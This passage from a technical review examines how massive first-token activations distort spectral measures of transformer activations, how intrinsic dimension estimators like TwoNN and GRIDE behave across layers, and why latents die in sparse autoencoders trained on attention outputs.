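The proof uses the direction of x₀. The first token contributes M to the sum of squares along this direction, and the other tokens contribute αR. The top direction maximises this sum, so its total is at least M + αR. The squared entries of X sum to M + R, so the top direction holds at least (M + αR)/(M + R) of the uncentred second moment.

Suppose one token has a squared length of 10,000 and 99 others have a squared length of 1. Then M is 10,000 and R is 99. Even if α is 0, the top direction holds at least 10,000/10,099, or 99%. If all 100 activations are perpendicular to each other, the uncentred measures are as follows:

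| Measure | All 100 tokens | Without the first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top direction | 99% | 1% |
| Participation ratio | 1.02 | 99 |
| Effective rank, squared singular values | 1.1 | 99 |
| Effective rank, plain singular values | 19.7 | 99 |
| Average cosine | 0 | 0 |

The 99 ordinary tokens are spread as evenly as possible, yet the participation ratio for the whole text is almost 1. The top direction still holds 99% of the variance after centring, because centring removes an offset that all tokens share, and here only one token is extreme. The plain version of effective rank is much less sensitive to a single extreme token. This may be one reason why Wang and colleagues, who use it, report values near 90% of the full dimension for the residual stream.

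The long vector barely affects the average cosine, because cosine doesn't depend on vector length and few random pairs include the first token. Massive activations at the first token can therefore explain a concentrated spectrum, but not the high average cosines in GPT-2 and other models. The guaranteed share of the top direction shrinks as the text gets longer. With 10,000 ordinary tokens instead of 99, it would be only 50%.

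### Do the middle layers compress the text?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the entropy of the squared singular values (the logarithm of effective rank) in six models on 7,500 maths problems. At the layers where the first token's activation became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer, entropy dropped and most attention heads began to use the first token as a sink. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the theorem's upper limit on entropy almost equals the measured value, so the first token accounts for nearly all of the concentration there.

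They then tested the cause in Llama 3 8B by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token, leaving all other tokens alone. The first token's activation was then at most twice as long as the others. Entropy stayed near 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads with a sink fell from 85–100% to zero. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, they had to remove the contributions of several layers to prevent the drop in entropy. In some models, the sinks persisted even when entropy no longer fell.

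The entropy of 0.5 is harder to interpret than the drop, because the paper gives it in bits but labels some of its plots as normalised entropy. An entropy of 0.5 bits would correspond to only 1.4 equally strong directions. Half the maximum entropy would correspond to the square root of the number of possible directions, or about 14 for a text of 200 tokens. Either way, the altered model's spectrum is far from flat, so the first token explains the collapse to nearly one direction but not all of the unevenness.

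Based on these results, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that transformers work in three phases. The early layers mix information between tokens, the middle layers (about 20 to 85% of the depth) compress it and largely stop mixing, and the last layers refine it for the next prediction. On this view, the middle layers keep the high-level context in a few dominant directions and discard redundant information. Simple classifiers trained on the activations do best at 25 to 75% of the depth, which the researchers see as a benefit of compression.

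The claim about mixing is plausible, since a head that attends mainly to the first token brings in little from the rest of the text. But the claim about compression doesn't follow from the theorem, which only compares the length of one activation with the lengths of the others and allows the others to spread over any number of directions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find that αR is small compared with M, so the other tokens contribute little to the dominant direction.

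That direction can't hold the context of the text either. The first token cannot attend to later tokens, so its activation contains no information about them, and after the spike it contains little about the first token itself. Its length doesn't reduce the information in the other activations, because normalisation rescales each token separately. Entropy can therefore be near zero even if every other token has thousands of features in superposition. Classifiers succeed on middle layers, which shows that those layers contain useful information, but low entropy isn't necessarily the reason.

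### Measurements without the first token

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how much of the centred variance lies along the first principal component, with and without the first token. They used activations from the middle of each network on Wikipedia text.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% |
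| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Activations in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B appear one-dimensional almost entirely because of the first token. If the top component holds a share p of the variance, the participation ratio lies between 1/p and 1/p². For GPT-2, this puts the ratio at no more than 1.07 with the first token and at least 25 without it. The variance is still uneven without the first token, since the top component holds about 4% of it and an equal share for each of the 768 components would be 0.13%.

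Leaving out the first token hardly changes the result in Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-7B. This could be due to massive activations at later tokens or to coordinates that vary strongly at all tokens, and omitting one position can't distinguish between these explanations. Omitting every token whose activation vector is unusually long, or reporting the spectrum separately for those tokens and the rest, would be more informative. Until someone does this, the extreme concentration in these two models is not evidence that ordinary tokens vary in only one direction.

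The choice of tokens may also explain some differences between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that the middle layers of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B needed only one or two components to explain 50 to 90% of the variance, while Llama 3 8B needed hundreds at every depth. The largest value was about 8,000 in Qwen's middle layers but only 30 to 40 in Llama. Yet Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that 99.8% of the vocabulary produced spikes in Llama 3 8B when placed first. Llama usually puts a special start token before the text, while GPT-2 and Qwen don't. If *Model Internal Sleuthing* sampled only words, it would have included the spike in GPT-2 and Qwen but missed it in Llama.

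The same concentration makes sparse autoencoders appear to work better than they do. If the first component holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the total variance is only about 1 − w times the unexplained share of the variance outside that component. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the variance outside the first component.

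The latents also become less reliable. Each training run can build the first component from a different group of latents, and removing one of them can badly damage the model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no close match in a second run. When Delisle and Tan removed the first component before training and added it back to the output afterwards, the share of the top 50 latents with a match rose from 4–40% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

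### Training models without spikes

Removing massive activations from a trained model usually harms it, but models can learn to work without them. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model in which each attention head had an extra learned key and value that did not depend on the text. This gave the heads something constant to attend to, and the model performed as well as the standard one without developing massive activations.

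Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested many more changes by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They counted a head as having a sink if it put more than 30% of its attention, on average, on one position in the first half of a text.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Normalise each block's output too | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
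| The same, but normalise only queries and keys on input | 10.0 | 42% | 92 |
| Replace normalisation with a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |
| Gate the attention output according to the current activation | 10.0 | 5% | 202 |
| Train only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13% | 38,470 |

The first four changes reduce the spikes by a factor of 7 to 40 without raising perplexity. Three of them leave the sinks largely intact, and the last change makes the spikes ten times larger while most of the sinks disappear. Spikes and sinks are therefore separable, although removing the spike from Llama 3 8B also removed its sinks. A finished model depends on the mechanism it learned, but a model trained under different conditions can create sinks in another way. An MLP isn't strictly necessary for spikes either, since a model built only from attention blocks still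 reached a largest value of 637. (The optimiser also affects extreme values, as the experiments with OrthoAdam showed.)

Gating attention does not always fully remove the pattern. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied models that combine ordinary attention with layers that need less compute because they keep a running state of fixed size. In these models, massive activations peak just before each ordinary attention layer and can fall afterwards, instead of staying constant through the middle of the network. The peaks occur in 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters, including the Qwen3.5 family, which already gates its attention. In small models of this type that Su and colleagues trained, adding such gates made the peaks much weaker but did not eliminate them. Deleting the four largest coordinates before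 each ordinary attention layer in already trained models lowered average accuracy by 22 to 64%.

Weakening the first token's influence in a finished model can be harmless, though. Shi and colleagues zeroed some coordinates of the first token's input to the attention blocks of a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, choosing those with the largest normalisation gains. Zeroing 10% of the coordinates raised the average score on five tests from 64.4 to 64.9, while zeroing all of them lowered it to 37.9. Zeroing all of them during fine-tuning as well brought the average back up to 62.2.

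These training experiments also suggest that language models can predict text well without compressing their middle layers to a nearly one-dimensional spectrum, since suppressing the spikes did not raise perplexity. But perplexity doesn't measure how well the middle layers work for classification or search, the tasks that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues expect to benefit most from compression.

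## Nearest-neighbour estimates of about twenty dimensions

A single activation with a large norm can make the spectrum of a text's activations look one-dimensional. Estimates of intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which activations vary locally, mostly avoid this problem because most studies use only the last token of each text. The estimates are still low, usually between 5 and 40, even though the activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

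### From neighbour distances to a dimension

The most common estimator is TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017. It assumes that the points around any given point are evenly spread in d dimensions, at least as far as the second-nearest neighbour. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If r₂ is known, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius, so the probability that the nearest neighbour lies within r₂/μ of the centre is μ^(−d). This is also the probability that the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds μ. The ratio therefore has the density

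d·μ^(−d−1) for μ ≥ 1,

and its logarithm has an average of 1/d. With N points, the estimate is one divided by the observed average:

d ≈ N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁).

In one dimension, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. In 20 dimensions it is 3.5% further away, and in 1,000 dimensions 0.07%. With 10,000 independent ratios, the estimate's standard error is only about 1%. Serious errors come instead from assuming that the points are evenly spread.

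GRIDE, a 2022 estimator, applies the same idea at larger distances. It uses the ratio μ of the distance to the 2j-th neighbour to the distance to the j-th, which has the density

d(μ^d − 1)^(j−1) / [B(j, j)·μ^(d(2j−1)+1)],

where B is the beta function, a constant for given j. The estimate is the d that makes the observed ratios most likely. For j = 1, the formula reduces to TwoNN's.

The choice of j matters because dimension can depend on scale. A crumpled sheet of paper looks three-dimensional at distances below its thickness, two-dimensional at somewhat larger distances, and three-dimensional again at the scale of the whole ball. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) therefore tried several values of j for each layer and chose one where the estimate was roughly stable.

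### The rise and fall over layers

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) applied TwoNN to transformers trained on proteins and images, averaging the activations of each sequence into one vector. In three protein models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters, the estimated dimension peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the network, then fell to between 5 and 7 and rose again near the end. In three image models, it peaked at about 25, 28 and 32 and fell only to about 22. Larger models had higher peaks, but the low point afterwards hardly depended on size.

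Cheng and colleagues found a similar peak in five language models with 4,096 coordinates, including Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B. They took 20-word sequences from books, web text and Wikipedia, kept the activation of the last token, and ran GRIDE on groups of 10,000 activations. The estimates were on the order of ten. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. When the researchers shuffled the words of each corpus before cutting it into sequences, the estimates stayed low in all layers. Untrained models had no peak either.

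Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the stage at which a model first forms an abstract representation of its input. Around the peak, small classifiers trained on the activations became less accurate at identifying sentence length and individual words, but reached roughly their best accuracy on grammar and meaning. Models with an earlier peak also predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across 15 combinations of model and corpus, though these included only five models. Valeriani and colleagues had found that abstract information was clearest after the peak, where the estimated dimension was low. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference may come partly from the methods, since the earlier study averaged over tokens and classified each point by its neighbours.

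Other samples give estimates in the same range. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) found TwoNN peaks of 19 to 22 in six GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with 768 to 2,048 coordinates. But the study used only about 1,800 activations per layer, taken at every token of some Wikipedia passages. Activations from the same passage are not independent, because their tokens share much of their context.

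Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, report intrinsic dimension estimates of roughly 5 to 37 for 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. The estimates clearly rose and then fell across layers in the outputs of the MLP blocks, but changed more gradually in the residual stream. They describe the estimates as noisy. Among models that performed above the baseline, the estimate for the last layer did not correlate with accuracy.

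Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of the tokens within a single text at about 5 to 15. With their main estimator, which tracks how points connect at different distances, scientific writing averaged about 8 and fiction about 10.5. These figures describe variation within one text, so they aren't comparable with estimates from the last tokens of thousands of texts.

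### Changes during training

Studies have found different trends in these estimates during training. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, averaged TwoNN estimates over the layers of Bloom, Pythia-2.8B and TinyLlama at successive points in training. The average rose sharply at first and later declined, which they interpret as expansion followed by compression into more compact concepts. In Pythia-6.9B, Cheng and colleagues found that the estimates grew in all layers during training and became more peaked across layers.

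Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, found a different pattern in three Pythia models, where the estimates fell sharply before about step 1,000 of 143,000 and then spread out across layers. The models began to improve on language tests at about the same step. The three studies used different texts and models, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but they don't support a general law of expansion followed by compression. The protein model that Valeriani and colleagues followed showed both at once late in training, as the estimate rose slightly at the peak and fell slightly in the layers after it.

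### Local and linear dimension as models grow

Lee and colleagues compared TwoNN with a linear measure, the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. They generated 17-word sentences from a fixed pattern with 12 open slots, each filled from its own list of 50 words. They then tied neighbouring slots together to reduce the number of independent choices from 12 to 6, 4 or 3. They applied both measures to the last-token activations of 10,000 sentences per condition in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

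The linear dimension grew in proportion to the number of coordinates, with a correlation above 0.99, and reached the thousands. The TwoNN estimate stayed on the order of ten, with no significant trend. Natural text showed the same contrast. Both results can be true, as with the closed curve that runs through 1,000 dimensions. However, the 99% threshold includes very faint directions, so the linear dimension would grow with width even if the additional directions held little but noise.

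The TwoNN estimate was about 25 higher for sentences with 12 independent choices than for sentences with three, although the number of choices differed by only nine. A single choice among 50 words can add more than one dimension, because 50 unrelated words can differ from each other in up to 49 directions.

When Lee and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, the TwoNN estimate fell and the linear dimension rose. They conclude that the nonlinear measure reflects meaning and the linear one reflects surface form. The linear dimension correlated strongly in most of the models with how poorly the text compressed, while TwoNN did not. But shuffling also changes the last word of each sentence, which is always one of 50 nouns in the original sentences and can be any of about 600 words after shuffling. The experiments on final words below suggest that this change alone may have lowered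 the TwoNN estimate. The shuffling test of Cheng and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because it keeps word frequencies the same at every position.

### How far the estimators fall short

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested TwoNN and an older estimator on 5,000 points spread evenly through balls of known dimension. Both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew greatly as the true dimension rose. Adding coordinates without changing the true dimension made little difference to the estimates.

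The estimates are too low because points in a high-dimensional space have no near neighbours unless the sample is enormous. If 10,000 points fill a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 evenly, the point nearest to the centre is about 10,000^(−1/d) away. This distance is 0.63 in 20 dimensions, 0.91 in 100 and 0.99 in 1,000. The local neighbourhood then covers most of the data, and the assumption that points are evenly spread as far as the second neighbour fails.

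The bias is large in the earlier example with one constant coordinate and 999 random ones. If the random coordinates are normally distributed, TwoNN would give a dimension of only about 190 with 10,000 vectors, when the true dimension is 999. GRIDE would give about 140 when comparing the 64th neighbour with the 32nd.

This bias is too small to explain estimates near 20 on its own. For evenly spread, normally distributed data and the same sample size, an estimate of 20 corresponds to a true dimension of about 25 to 30. If activations vary in hundreds of dimensions, something else must also be lowering the estimates, such as clusters or a very uneven spectrum, both of which are common in language models.

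### Can the dimension rise from layer to layer?

Schulte and Rügamer also argue that the rise in estimated dimension in early layers can't reflect the true dimension, even if the bias is consistent. They define the dimension at a point as the limit of log P(r) / log r as r approaches zero, where P(r) is the probability that a random activation lies within distance r of the point. If activations evenly fill d dimensions near the point, P(r) is proportional to r^d for small r, so the limit is d.

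A function is *Lipschitz* if it multiplies distances by at most a fixed factor L. Such a function sends everything within r of a point to within Lr of the point's image, so the ball of radius Lr around the image holds at least as much probability as the original ball. The factor L only adds a constant to log r, and that constant becomes negligible as r approaches zero, so the output's dimension can't exceed the input's. Linear maps, the usual activation functions and normalisation layers are Lipschitz. Standard attention is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded, a condition that Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge.

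For image networks in which each layer's whole output counts as one point, this theorem contradicts a rising estimate. They claim the same contradiction for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, where the estimates for the last tokens of 10,000 texts also rose in the early layers. But the theorem doesn't apply to the last token by itself, because attention brings in information from the other tokens. If all texts have the same length and end in the same word, the last token starts as the same vector in every text, and a single point has dimension zero. After the first attention block, its activations differ between texts. Under the theorem, the last token's dimension can't exceed that of *all* the tokens' activations in the previous layer taken together, but it can still rise from one layer to the next.

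Their argument about discrete text is stronger. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only countably many texts of finite length, and each layer can produce only countably many activations. Any activation that occurs has some positive probability c, so P(r) never falls below c however small the ball becomes. The limit that defines the intrinsic dimension of a language model's activations is therefore exactly zero at every layer. (Schulte and Rügamer don't extend this to images, because light varies continuously and pixels only approximate it.) An estimate of 20 makes sense only as a description of the activations at some finite distance, not as an approximation to the exact value.

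### What moves the estimates

Schulte and Rügamer then examined why the estimates rise and fall. Activations grow longer with depth, and the distances between them grow in a similar pattern. Multiplying all distances by the same factor wouldn't change the estimate, because their ratios would stay the same. In the early layers, however, near and far neighbours move away by similar amounts, which raises the estimate. For example, if two neighbours at distances 10 and 11 move to 20 and 21, their ratio falls from 1.10 to 1.05, and the dimension it implies doubles from about 10 to 20. In later layers, distant neighbours move away slightly faster than near ones, and the estimate declines.

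The average cosine between last-token activations stayed nearly constant across layers, at about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia, so it can't explain why the estimates change from layer to layer. The entropy of the centred spectrum (the logarithm of effective rank, computed from squared singular values) followed the estimates closely. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions.

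Such a link is to be expected because, when many directions contribute to the distance between two random points, their contributions average out and all distances become nearly equal. A more even spectrum strengthens this effect, which brings the ratios closer to 1 and raises the estimate. The link is weaker when a single direction dominates. If the constant coordinate in the earlier example varied with a variance of 900, the centred participation ratio would fall from 999 to 4.4, but the TwoNN estimate would fall only from about 190 to about 160. The estimate changes less because a point can still have neighbours with nearly the same value in that coordinate, and those neighbours differ from it in all the others.

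### How the number of final words changes the result

The choice of texts can affect the estimate as much as the choice of model. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, took Wikipedia passages and cut each off at a noun in its fourth sentence. Every sample had N = 10,000 passages, but the number n of distinct final nouns ranged from 1 to 10,000, so each noun ended N/n passages, all with different contexts.

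They ran GRIDE with the k-th neighbour as the farther one and the k/2-th as the nearer. Activations for the same word usually lie closer to each other than to those for other words. Whether the estimator compares contexts of one word or different words therefore depends on how many passages share a noun. For k = 64, it uses the 32nd and 64th neighbours:

| Distinct nouns | Passages per noun | Others with the same noun | 32nd neighbour | 64th neighbour |
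|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 99 | same noun | same noun |
| 250 | 40 | 39 | same noun | different noun |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9 | different noun | different noun |

With 100 nouns, the estimate describes how one noun's activation varies with context. With 1,000, it describes how different nouns are arranged. The change begins when each noun has k passages, so that N/n = k, or

n = N/k.

For N = 10,000 and k = 64, this is about 156 nouns. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it predicted the change at all six scales tested, from k = 16 to k = 512.

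The effect of vocabulary also reverses at this point. Below it, samples with more distinct nouns have lower estimates. Above it, estimates are higher overall, and adding nouns raises them further until they level off. Osman and colleagues found the change at the predicted point in eight models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It also appeared with a different estimator and with a mixture of word classes. The assumption about neighbours holds well in early and middle layers, where almost all nearest neighbours share the same word. In the last layers, this proportion falls to 20–40% in the most varied samples.

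The way words are sampled can reverse a comparison between word classes. In Qwen3-8B, nouns had clearly higher estimates than prepositions at k = 128, but the sample had over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. On average, about four passages ended with each noun and over 200 with each preposition. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each class with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher estimates.

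Random samples of ordinary text probably mix both cases. Roughly one word in twenty in English text is "the", so it would end about 500 of 10,000 random sequences, while many rarer words would end only one. A single estimate for such a sample reflects both the contexts of frequent words and the differences between rare ones.

### What the estimates can still support

These estimates are easiest to defend as measurements of how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, at the finite scales that the sample can resolve. This growth rate is well defined for discrete text, and it can change while the exact dimension stays the same.

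For example, suppose activations fill a 21-dimensional box with one side of length 1 and 20 sides of length one millionth. With 10,000 points, TwoNN would give about 1, because neighbours differ almost entirely along the long side. A layer that stretches the short sides to length 1 would raise the estimate above ten, although the exact dimension is 21 before and after. The higher estimate reflects a real change in shape, which may affect the model's computation because later layers can hardly use differences of a millionth at limited precision.

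On this reading, the peak in the middle layers is fairly well established. Osman and colleagues found it at every scale, whether the estimator compared contexts of the same word or of different words. They attribute a second, sharper peak in the late layers of some samples to a change between these two kinds of comparison. Neither result shows what causes the middle peak, and Cheng and colleagues found only a correlation between it and grammar and meaning.

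Comparisons are most reliable when the texts differ only in the property of interest. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of English sentences in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one set, the sentences in each pair differed only in whether "and" or "that" joined the clauses. The sentences with "that", which nest one clause inside another, had higher dimension estimates in all six models from around the middle peak onwards, with the difference starting earlier in Qwen.

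In another set, a clause came either in the middle of the sentence or at its end. Sentences with the clause in the middle, which people find harder to process, had higher estimates up to about the peak. After the peak, the difference disappeared, and in four models it reversed. Every sentence in both sets ended in a present participle, so differences in final words are an unlikely explanation. Baroni and colleagues interpret only the differences between matched sentences, because the absolute values largely followed sentence length and probably also depended on the number of sentences.

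In a sample of unrelated texts, even an activation's nearest neighbour may differ from it in many features at once, and activations built from thousands of sparse features might still produce a low estimate. An estimate of 20 therefore doesn't limit the number of features that can vary around a given activation. To measure that number, researchers would need many slight variations of the same text.

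## The rank of attention outputs and its effect on sparse autoencoders

Unlike nearest-neighbour estimates, the spectrum of the activations shows how many linear directions they occupy over a large body of text. The spectrum directly affects sparse autoencoders because they rebuild each activation from a fixed set of directions. Wang and colleagues measured the spectrum for the residual stream and for the separate outputs of attention and MLP blocks.

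### Spectra at three places in the network

Wang and colleagues collected 10 million activations at each place and subtracted the mean. They left out activations whose length was more than five standard deviations from the average. These results are for the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Measure, as a share of 4,096 | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, plain singular values | about 60% | about 90% | about 90% |
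| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Components needed to recover 99% of the loss | 39.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

Sampling error is negligible. Five separate samples gave an average effective rank of 2,523 for the attention output, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

For the last row, Wang and colleagues kept only the top n components of the activations and ran the rest of the model. The recovered share is the improvement this gives over zeroing the activations, divided by the improvement from leaving them intact. The attention output needs about 1,600 components and the residual stream almost 4,000, so even low-variance directions in the residual stream affect predictions. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed so far, while zeroing an attention output removes a single update.

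Attention outputs also had a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma 2 and Qwen3. The residual stream's effective rank was less consistent. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, it was 990 out of 2,560, below the attention output's 1,122. In Qwen3-8B, it was 3,140 on Chinese text but 2,000 on code.

A low-rank update can still raise the rank of the residual stream it is added to. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured the stream's effective rank before and after each block at the bottleneck layer of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On average, attention raised the effective rank by 5.4% and the MLP lowered it by 6.6%.

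### Overlapping heads and the output matrix

An attention block in Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads, each of which produces 128 numbers per token. The block concatenates these outputs into a vector Z with 4,096 entries and multiplies it by an output matrix W to get O = ZW. Each head can therefore write to at most 128 dimensions of the residual stream. Together, the heads can span all 4,096 dimensions only if their subspaces don't overlap. If they overlap, some directions receive contributions from several heads and others receive almost none.

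If every head wrote evenly into its own random 128-dimensional subspace, chance overlap between the subspaces would lower the effective rank to about 80% of the full dimension. The measured 60% suggests that training concentrates the outputs further.

To find where this happens, Wang and colleagues split the variance of O along a direction e into two factors. With v = We,

variance of O along e = (variance of Z along v) × |v|².

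The first factor depends on what the heads compute, and the second on how strongly the output matrix passes it on. The strongest directions of O mostly follow the variance of Z, while the output matrix mainly causes the decline in variance among the weakest. The low rank therefore comes largely from the learned weights, but this doesn't explain why training produces such weights.

### Why rank figures disagree

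Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the residual stream is nearly rank one in the middle layers, but Wang and colleagues found it close to full rank in those layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues analysed each text separately, kept the first token, did not subtract the mean and used squared singular values.

The figures of Delisle and Tan for Llama-3.1-8B help to separate these choices. As noted earlier, the first principal component's share of the centred variance was 97% with the first token and 3% without it. If the other 4,095 components shared the rest equally, the effective rank would be:

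| Version of effective rank | All tokens | Without the first |
|---|---|---|
| Squared singular values | 1.5 | about 3,700 |
| Plain singular values | about 2,800 | about 4,100 |

The same activations would have an effective rank of 1.5 or 2,800, depending only on the squaring. Real spectra decline more gradually, which lowers all four values. All four are for centred activations, so centring can't explain the differences in this table. Without centring, a shared offset could add another dominant direction.

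Wang and colleagues' limit on length removes most of the massive activations. It removes all of them if they are equally long, the other activations are short by comparison, and fewer than one in 26 activations is massive. Delisle and Tan applied a similar filter to the middle of Qwen3-8B. Dropping the 0.8% of activations that were more than five times the median length reduced the first component's share from 99.1% to 2.5%. This result makes it more likely that extreme activations at later tokens also explain the concentration that remained in Qwen2.5-7B after Delisle and Tan removed only the first token.

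The first component's share of the variance also depends on whether the text begins with a start token. In Llama-3.1-8B without a start token, the share was still 91% after Delisle and Tan omitted the first position. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the start token lowered the share for all tokens from 77% to 9%.

*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) reports very low ranks in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, about 0.1% of the maximum for queries and keys and about 0.5% for values (the vectors that attention averages over tokens). The paper calls all three attention outputs, but a block computes them before it combines information from different tokens. The paper also uses a different measure, stable rank, which depends only on the strongest direction's share of the sum of squares. In the earlier example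 with one coordinate fixed at 30, the uncentred stable rank is 2.1, or 0.2% of the dimension, although the plain effective rank is 932.

### How latents die

A sparse autoencoder can learn only from latents that fire. A latent that never fires receives no gradient through its encoder weights, so it can't move towards a useful direction. Wang and colleagues count a latent as dead if it doesn't fire on any of 10 million tokens. They mainly used *top-k* autoencoders, which keep the k largest latent values for each token and set the rest to zero. With 32,768 latents, the dead shares in Llama-3.1-8B were:

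| Activations | Effective rank | Dead at k = 32 | Dead at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 7 | 2,351 | 90% | 57% |
| Attention output, layer 15 | 2,506 | 80% | 26% |
| Attention output, layer 23 | 2,654 | 70% | 39% |
| Residual stream, layer 7 | 3,664 | 7% | 0% |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 3,611 | 46% | 0.1% |
| Residual stream, layer 23 | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Attention outputs always had far more dead latents, but effective rank can't be the only cause. The three residual streams have nearly the same rank, yet at k = 32 the share of their latents that are dead ranges from 0.3% to 46%.

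Wang and colleagues attribute the deaths to a mismatch between the latents' random starting directions and the *active subspace*, the directions in which the activations vary most. A random direction always lies partly inside that subspace. If the activations filled 768 of 4,096 dimensions, about 43% of its length would be inside. But a latent that starts in a random direction can still never be among the k selected if other latents respond more strongly to every token.

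Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that concentrated variance can cause dead latents. They studied Evo1, a genome model in which four of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. Even after centring, 73% of latents were dead before any training. They then made the spectrum more even by replacing each eigenvalue λ with λ^(1−a) and raising a from 0 to 1. The share of dead latents fell steadily and reached zero at about a = 0.6. Standardising each coordinate, which leaves correlations in place, reduced the share only to 49%.

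Attention outputs are probably not concentrated in few enough directions for so many latents to die at the start. Simon and colleagues found that centring left many dead latents only in layers whose effective rank, computed from squared singular values, was below about 2% of the dimension. Centring removed all initial deaths in the residual streams of GPT-2 and Pythia. The latents in Wang and colleagues' attention autoencoders may therefore die mostly during training. Wang and colleagues leave the causal mechanism open.

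A shared offset can also kill latents. If μ is the average activation and w is a latent's encoder direction, the latent's initial value is

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ).

If w·μ is very negative, the second term never raises the sum above zero. Simon and colleagues define γ as the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of coordinate standard deviations. For 100,000 activations, they estimate the share of latents that never exceed zero as Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 0.001% for γ = 1 and 39% for γ = 15. The example with a coordinate at 30 has a γ of only 0.95, so its offset would keep hardly any latents below zero. Many more latents die because they never rank among the k largest. Wang and colleagues start all biases at zero, so an offset may have contributed to the dead latents they observed.

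Latents can also die without these problems in a real model's activations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found many dead latents on artificial data when few could fire at once, even with an extra loss designed to revive them. These latents fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive in the test. The paper attributes the dead latents to training settling into a poor solution.

### Starting latents in the active subspace

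Wang and colleagues' remedy changes only the starting weights:

1. Collect a batch of activations and subtract their mean.
2. Compute the singular vectors and keep the top 768.
3. Draw random decoder directions and project each one onto the subspace these vectors span.
4. Use the transpose of the decoder as the encoder, and train as usual.

The latents can leave the subspace during training. Projecting onto a random subspace of the same size made the results worse, so the improvement depends on choosing high-variance directions.

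With 32,768 latents and k = 50 on layer 15's attention output, the method reduced the average number of dead latents from 16,144, about half the dictionary, to 4. Reviving these latents lowered the reconstruction error only from 33.4% to 31.7% of the variance, a relative reduction of about 5%. An auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on the remaining error left 55 latents dead and gave an error of 32.2%.

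With a million latents, 87% were dead under standard training. The new starting weights alone left more dead latents than the auxiliary loss did, although they gave better reconstruction. To reduce the share of dead latents to below 1%, Wang and colleagues also replaced Adam with SparseAdam, which updates a latent's running averages only when the latent has a nonzero gradient. Under Adam, these averages shrink towards zero while a latent is inactive. With the settings used, the first gradient after a long inactive period then causes a step about three times the learning rate, which can make the latent inactive again.

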